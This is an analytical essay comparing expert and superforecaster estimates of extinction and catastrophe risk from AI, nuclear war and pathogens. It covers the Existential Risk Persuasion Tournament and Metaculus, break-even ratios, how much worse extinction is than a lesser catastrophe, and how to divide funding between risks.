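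The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%, which could have influenced participants. Some of the estimates covered existential catastrophe rather than extinction. If participants used them as a guide to extinction, the numerator of AI's ratio is too high. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable answer and didn't want to exceed it. If so, the most worried participants' extinction forecasts were too low.

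Answers of exactly zero also suggest that forecasters have trouble with small numbers. Besides the ten zeros for nuclear extinction, Grilo found seven among 163 forecasts for extinction from AI, most of them from superforecasters. He considers zero unreasonable as a literal forecast but assumes that these people meant an astronomically small chance. Zeros have little effect on the median, since leaving out the ten zeros among the 161 nuclear forecasts moves it up by only five places. They matter more for individual ratios, because someone who answers zero for extinction has a ratio of zero, however deadly they think most nuclear wars would be.

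Without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37% for AI, and from about seven in a million to 4% for nuclear weapons. The highest AI forecast was roughly 390,000 times the lowest, compared with less than 6,000 times for nuclear weapons. The numerator of the AI ratio therefore depends much more on who answers. At the low end, the forecasts were higher for nuclear weapons than for AI, which is rarely true of the medians.

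Because the probability of catastrophe can't exceed 100%, a person who gives AI a 37% chance of ending humanity must have an extinction-to-catastrophe ratio of at least 37%. A person who says one in a million could have almost any ratio, since they might think a catastrophe is almost impossible but would usually kill everyone, or that one is fairly likely but humanity would almost always survive it.

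### Who answered, and what they stood to gain

The XPT's experts were people who were available and willing to take part, not a random sample of their professions. Karger calls them a convenience sample and would rather have drawn them from a defined population. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported attending a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk and know Ord's estimates.

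This could easily have raised the experts' AI ratio, but it doesn't explain why AI's ratio is so far above nuclear war's. The superforecasters included far fewer people with ties to the movement, and their AI ratio was almost ten times their nuclear one, compared with less than four times among the experts. Grilo also pointed out that one might have expected experts familiar with effective altruism to give low estimates of nuclear extinction. Ord put even existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%, yet the nuclear experts' median for extinction was 0.55%.

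Self-selection could have raised or lowered the forecasts. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on an unusual tournament are probably unusually open to arguments about the end of the world. Karger worried that some of the most alarmed experts had stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong.

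About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how people changed their minds but a smaller one for the final forecasts, because those who stayed changed little. However, the AI experts' median for extinction fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end. Arguments, outside news and departures could each have contributed to that fall. If the AI experts' median for catastrophe had stayed at 12%, their extinction-to-catastrophe ratio would have fallen from 50% to 25%.

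Participants' effort also varied. Some recalled teammates who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Medians limit the effect of a few careless answers, but they don't help if many people think hard about the chance of a catastrophe and then guess at the number of zeros in their extinction forecast.

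The published medians come from participants' own long-range forecasts, which reciprocal scoring did not reward for accuracy. In a separate experiment, the institute divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One was unpaid, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. This suggests that incentives could improve the XPT forecasts, but the experiment used short-range questions whose answers the researchers could check.

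Metaculus has an even harder problem, because its users earn points for accuracy but can't collect them after human extinction. A user who cares only about points should therefore answer 0%, which is the best answer in every future where points are still awarded. The same incentive applies to near extinction, since survivors probably wouldn't keep a forecasting website running. Tamay's question about AI isn't due to resolve until 2101 anyway. These incentives would lower the ratio for every danger, so they can't explain why users gave AI a ratio of 45% or 68% but nuclear war a ratio near 5%.

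Two reviewers assessed the XPT report for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). They asked for further statistical measures and more statistical inference, which estimates how much the results might differ in another sample. The Unjournal later had an AI model compare the report with the published journal article. According to that comparison, some changes may have responded to the reviews, but the researchers had not adopted several major suggestions, including the request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the comparison could be mistaken or the suggestions unwarranted.

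The criticism is particularly relevant to the ratio, because it combines the sampling error of two medians. The report did give confidence intervals for the medians. For extinction from all causes, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom, and for general existential-risk experts it was about five times. These intervals reflect only sampling error in the group's median, not how uncertain each forecaster was or how likely the median is to be right. An interval for the ratio can't be calculated from the published medians, because it would also have to account for the same people answering both questions.

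### What the 2025 accuracy study tested

If short-range accuracy showed who understands extinction best, readers could give more weight to those forecasters' ratios. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for research of this kind, called for tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while exploring longer-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

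| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but not overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for instance. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is some reason to prefer group medians to any one forecaster's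 opinion.

The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk, so a reader can't use these results to choose between the superforecasters' ratio of 1.3% for engineered pathogens and the experts' 33%. The study also compared accuracy with the probability of each risk, not with the ratio. Two people who both put extinction at 0.1% would look alike in that comparison even if one put catastrophe at 0.2% and the other at 10%, which would make their ratios 50% and 1%.

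The study also didn't test whether forecasters can accurately estimate probabilities as tiny as the extinction risks in the numerator. The rule that nothing would change did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Low forecasts score well on such questions, but the scores barely differ between one low forecast and another. Among 1,000 independent events, a forecaster who gives each a 0.07% chance expects fewer than one to happen, and a forecaster who gives each a 0.7% chance expects seven. With only a few dozen questions, usually none of the events would happen, whichever forecaster was right.

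The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress bears more directly on the ratio, at least for earlier deadlines. If the most dangerous systems arrive sooner than they expected, their AI ratio of 4% for 2050 is probably too low. But faster progress could also lower the ratio by bringing more warning and more accidents short of extinction, and Metaculus users lowered their AI ratio after 2024, while AI was improving quickly.

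Short-range questions may be poor at separating worried forecasters from unworried ones. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. An equally good explanation is that the two sides disagree about whether anyone would survive AI systems that don't exist yet, and three years of progress can't show which side is right.

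## When does the ratio decide which risk ranks first?

The order of the extinction probabilities is enough to tell which danger is most likely to end humanity. An error in the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio therefore matters here only if it changes that order, and the size of error needed can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The break-even ratio

Because the probability of extinction equals the probability of catastrophe times the ratio, danger A is more likely than danger B to cause extinction when

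ratio of A > P(extinction from B) / P(catastrophe from A).

The right-hand side is A's break-even ratio. The XPT superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were 0.074% for extinction by nuclear weapons and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, so AI's break-even ratio is about 3.5%. Their forecasts imply an actual ratio of 18%. Even if that ratio were five times too high, AI would still rank slightly above nuclear weapons for extinction risk.

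The margin is smaller in some parts of the sample. The 78 superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey gave AI extinction a probability about three times the full group's median for nuclear extinction. Among the 16 who best predicted other people's answers, the AI ratio was 4.8%, only slightly above the break-even ratio of 4.1%. But that comparison uses the nuclear forecast of all the superforecasters, and these 16 forecasters' own nuclear forecast was probably lower.

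The order can also change if the nuclear ratio is wrong. If a superforecaster kept the 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe but accepted the general existential-risk experts' view that about one in ten such catastrophes would end in extinction, the chance of extinction by nuclear weapons would rise to 0.39%, almost the same as for AI. Someone unsure which risk ranks first could therefore learn as much from research on nuclear winter as from research on AI.

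Errors that affect both ratios equally make no difference. The same condition can be written as

ratio of A / ratio of B > P(catastrophe from B) / P(catastrophe from A).

For the superforecasters, the right-hand side is 4 divided by 2.13, or 1.9. AI ranks first on extinction as long as its ratio is at least 1.9 times that of nuclear war, and it is almost ten times as high based on their medians. The order would stay the same even if people's trouble with tiny probabilities inflated both ratios a hundredfold.

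AI has a much larger margin on Metaculus. The September 2023 forecasts gave a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 0.07% chance of near extinction from engineered pathogens and a 0.06% chance of near extinction from nuclear war. AI ranks above both as a near-extinction risk if its ratio is above about 1.1%, and above the catch-all category of "other risks" if its ratio is above 2.1%. Its ratio was 55%, and the later fall to 30% would not change the order.

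The comparison is closer in the site's more recent community forecasts, where users attribute about as many catastrophes to nuclear war (26%) as to AI (25%). With a nuclear ratio of 5%, AI's break-even ratio is 5.2%. That is five times the earlier figure but only about a sixth of the 30% ratio that users gave for AI.

### When the order reverses

The ratio matters less if the danger that ranks first on extinction is also the most likely to cause a catastrophe. The XPT's domain experts put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with 8% for nuclear weapons and 3% for engineered pathogens. If all three dangers had the same ratio, AI would still rank first on extinction. AI's ratio would have to fall from 25% to below 8.3% for engineered pathogens to outrank AI, and to below 4.6% for nuclear weapons to do so.

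In other comparisons, the danger more likely to cause a catastrophe is less likely to cause extinction. The table lists four such reversals. The break-even and actual ratios are for the danger more likely to cause extinction, and the Metaculus row uses near-extinction rather than extinction.

| Forecasters | Leads on catastrophe | Leads on extinction | Break-even ratio | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
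| XPT superforecasters | Nuclear war | AI | 3.5% | 18% |
| XPT superforecasters | Natural pathogens | Engineered pathogens | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| XPT domain experts | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | 18% | 33% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | 3.9% | 4.6% |

The experts' reversal is fragile because the 1% that Williams gives for extinction from engineered pathogens is one biorisk expert's answer. If that expert had said 0.5%, nuclear weapons would have ranked higher on both measures, because the nuclear experts' median was 0.55%. The Metaculus reversal depends on a difference of 0.01 percentage points and didn't exist in June 2022, when engineered pathogens led on both measures.

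The ratio can also change how different kinds of AI catastrophe rank. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 9.1% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI, and a 16.9% chance of other catastrophes related to it, such as a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that AI makes more likely. But the estimates for existential catastrophes, from which humanity never recovers, are almost equal, at 5.7% and 6.0%. In these estimates, 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes are existential, and loss of control would rank first if that share were 66%. The difference is far too small to decide which kind deserves more attention. Existential catastrophes also include some that people survive, so these estimates don't show which kind is more likely to kill everyone.

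### The deadline changes the order

The superforecasters consider nuclear war more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI more likely to do so by 2050. The table combines Hadshar's AI medians with the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear medians. "Experts" again means the specialists in each risk.

| Group and deadline | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction | AI's break-even ratio | AI's actual ratio |
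|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 10% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.4% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3.5% | 18% |
| Experts, 2030 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 6% | 6% |
| Experts, 2050 | 1.1% | 0.12% | 2.4% | 22% |
| Experts, 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 4.6% | 25% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is the same for AI and nuclear war, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe by then was almost three times as likely as an AI one. For 2050, their medians for both extinction and catastrophe are higher for AI.

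The superforecasters' medians imply that AI's total extinction risk passes nuclear war's between 2030 and 2050, but not when. If each annual risk is constant over those twenty years, the crossover comes in 2031. If each total instead grows by its own constant percentage a year, it comes in about 2044. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups underestimated AI progress in the first three years, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. The superforecasters who best predicted others' answers would probably put the crossover later, because their median for AI extinction by 2050 was only 0.002%, a fifth of the full group's figure for nuclear weapons.

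### How much worse is extinction?

Most people who compare these dangers care about catastrophes that humanity survives as well as about extinction. One way to combine the two is to count each lesser catastrophe as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of k. Write C for the probability of catastrophe and E for the probability of extinction. A catastrophe with survivors then has probability C − E, and

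expected loss = (C − E) + kE = C + (k − 1)E.

If k is 1, this ranks dangers by the chance of catastrophe alone. As k grows, the order approaches the one for extinction alone. With the superforecasters' medians for 2100, AI overtakes nuclear war when

k > 1 + (4 − 2.13) / (0.38 − 0.074) ≈ 7.

If only deaths count, AI ranks first when the average lesser catastrophe kills less than about 14% of humanity, and nuclear war ranks first when it kills more. At that share, extinction is about 7 times as bad as the lesser catastrophe, so k is about 7. For comparison, k is 10 if the average lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity and 4 if it kills a quarter.

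*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses the superforecasters' medians to calculate expected deaths by 2100. AI accounts for 61 million, including 39 million from extinction, and nuclear weapons account for 49 million, including 8 million from extinction. AI ranks first because the calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum that counts as a catastrophe. The calculation also counts a tenth of the deaths from extinction twice, but AI still ranks first after correcting this, with 57 million expected deaths to nuclear weapons' 48 million. If catastrophes short of extinction kill a quarter of humanity on average, nuclear weapons rank first, with about 109 million expected deaths to AI's 85 million.

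Nuclear catastrophes with survivors probably kill well over 14% of humanity on average. In the famine models, wars with 250 to 500 warheads kill 15% to 40% of humanity, and the largest war kills 85%. If the average is 40%, AI catastrophes with survivors would have to kill an average of 72% for the two risks to have equal expected deaths. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' medians and the famine models, and counts only deaths this century, should therefore probably rank nuclear war first. Doubts about nuclear winter weaken this conclusion.

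The case for ranking nuclear war first is stronger when the deadline is earlier. With a 2050 deadline, AI ranks above nuclear war only if k is greater than 56. If k is based only on deaths, it can't exceed 10, because every catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity. With a 2030 deadline, nuclear war ranks first whatever k is.

The same limit applies to the reversal in the domain experts' forecasts. Engineered pathogens rank above nuclear war only if k is above 12, so the forecasts imply more expected deaths from nuclear war. AI ranks first for every k because the experts give it the highest probability of both catastrophe and extinction.

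### Future generations

A much higher k is reasonable if the lives of people who don't exist yet count. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania, uses a standard economic formula to explain the difference between extinction and a catastrophe that people recover from. In the formula, the value of the future is the sum of each year's wellbeing, discounted for later years and multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war or pandemic lowers wellbeing until people recover, but extinction sets the survival term to 0 and so removes the wellbeing of every later year.

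How much those years matter is partly a moral question. The lecture contrasts the total view, on which additional happy lives make the world better, with person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but does not harm people who are never born, so k stays close to the number of deaths.

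On the total view, k also depends on the discount rate. The table shows k at different discount rates, assuming that the world's population and wellbeing would stay constant forever without a catastrophe, and that the population recovers in a straight line over the 50 years after a lesser catastrophe.

| Annual discount rate | k if a tenth die | k if half die |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 3 |
| 3% | 21 | 4 |
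| 1% | 47 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 407 | 81 |

At discount rates of 3% to 5%, which the Australian Treasury lecture describes as common in economics, the order still depends on how deadly lesser catastrophes are. At 1% or less, k is above 7 in both columns, so AI ranks first on the superforecasters' medians. The lecture's objection to high rates for human lives is that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years.

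Other dangers would make humanity's future shorter and so worth less. A 20% risk of extinction in every century would affect k as much as a discount rate of about 0.2%. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population, k would still be about 190. A pessimist about the long-term future can therefore accept a much lower k than an optimist and still rank AI first.

The formula assumes that humanity recovers from every catastrophe that leaves survivors, which may not be true. If about 8% of nuclear wars with survivors permanently prevented recovery, and no AI catastrophes with survivors did, nuclear war would rank equal with AI even at very high k. But an AI that left some people alive and kept permanent control would also prevent recovery, and this may well be more likely than a nuclear war that leaves survivors who can never recover.

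### Varying the ratio and the weight together

The next table varies AI's ratio and k to show how the two uncertainties interact. It holds fixed the superforecasters' chance of an AI catastrophe and both of their nuclear forecasts for 2100. The middle three columns give AI's expected loss divided by that of nuclear war, so AI ranks first when the number is above 1.

| AI ratio | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | AI ranks first if k exceeds |
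|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | never |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 59 |
| 18% | 0.85 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 14 | 3 |

If AI's ratio is 2%, nuclear war ranks first no matter how much weight extinction gets for the loss of future generations, because 2% is below the break-even ratio of 3.5%. At 50%, AI ranks first unless the average catastrophe short of extinction kills more than about a third of humanity.

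The 5% row roughly matches the view of the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers. At that ratio, AI ranks first only for someone who gives considerable weight to future people, so two readers could agree on every forecast and still rank the risks differently because their moral views differ.

### Dividing money and researchers

XPT participants also said, both before and after the tournament, how they would divide three resources among risks. According to Hadshar, these were an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on avoiding catastrophes. Experts gave AI the largest share of all three in both surveys. Superforecasters did too, except that after the tournament they gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

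This exception fits the superforecasters' forecasts. They ranked nuclear weapons first for catastrophic risk, the subject of the $50 billion question, and AI first for existential risk, the subject of the $10,000 question. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because they had given AI the largest share of the $50 billion before the tournament.

Hadshar suggests another explanation, that participants considered AI underfunded. The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to existing efforts, so participants would have reason to give less to risks that already receive a lot of money. The $50 billion question removes all existing spending, so this explanation predicts that AI's percentage share would be lowest on that question, as it was in both groups and both surveys.

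A ranking by probability or expected loss can't settle such a division, because money may reduce some dangers more easily than others. The benefit of spending on a danger is

benefit = expected loss × share of the loss that the spending prevents.

With the superforecasters' medians and a k of 10, AI's expected loss is only 19% higher than that of nuclear war. If a given sum would prevent 1% of the nuclear loss but only 0.8% of the AI loss, spending it on nuclear risk would do more good. With a k of 1,000, AI's expected loss is almost five times as high, so the same sum would have to prevent about five times as large a share of the nuclear loss to do as much good there. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk from AI, its rank would be irrelevant to funding.

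*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates the cost of saving the equivalent of one human life, counting only people alive now. Its rough figures are $375 for preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, $1,000 for biological risks and $1,250 for nuclear war, compared with $4,500 for global health programmes such as distributing bed nets. AI ranks first on these figures, but giving strong priority to existential risks on this basis depends on claims about tractability that the post calls far from obvious. If reducing AI risk cost four times as much as estimated, AI would rank below both biological risks and nuclear war.

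Governments may have good reasons not to rely on a high k. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing such disasters. They argue that democratic governments should not be guided by one argument from longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, because following it would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. A government that took their advice would choose a k closer to the value implied by counting deaths, where the order of AI and nuclear war is least certain.

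*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies their method to the XPT forecasts, valuing an American life at $7 million and discounting by 3% a year. Added together, its values for catastrophe and extinction by 2100 imply that the United States should be willing to pay about $16 billion to reduce AI risk by a hundredth of its current level, and $13 billion for the same proportional reduction in nuclear risk. For risks up to 2050, nuclear weapons rank first, at $22 billion compared with $12 billion for AI. The totals for 2100 are too low, because the calculation discounts every death as if it happened in the final year. But discounting doesn't explain the change in order, since AI also causes fewer expected deaths than nuclear weapons by 2050.

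Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. This complicates dividing a budget between risks, and Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, found that people handle such problems poorly. Suppose one risk has a 90% chance of ending humanity and another has a 50% chance, so the chance of surviving both is 5%. Cutting the larger risk by ten percentage points doubles that to 10%, while the same cut to the smaller risk raises it only to 6%. This effect hardly matters at the XPT's much lower probabilities. Using the superforecasters' medians, cutting a risk by 0.01 percentage points improves the chance of survival by an amount only 0.3% larger for AI than for nuclear war.

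The ratio also affects which kind of protection to fund. Preventing half of all nuclear catastrophes would halve the expected loss from nuclear war. If refuges instead saved only the last survivors, and so halved the ratio without preventing any catastrophe, the expected loss would fall by 7% for nuclear war and 31% for AI with a k of 10. With a k of 1,000, both losses would fall by almost half.
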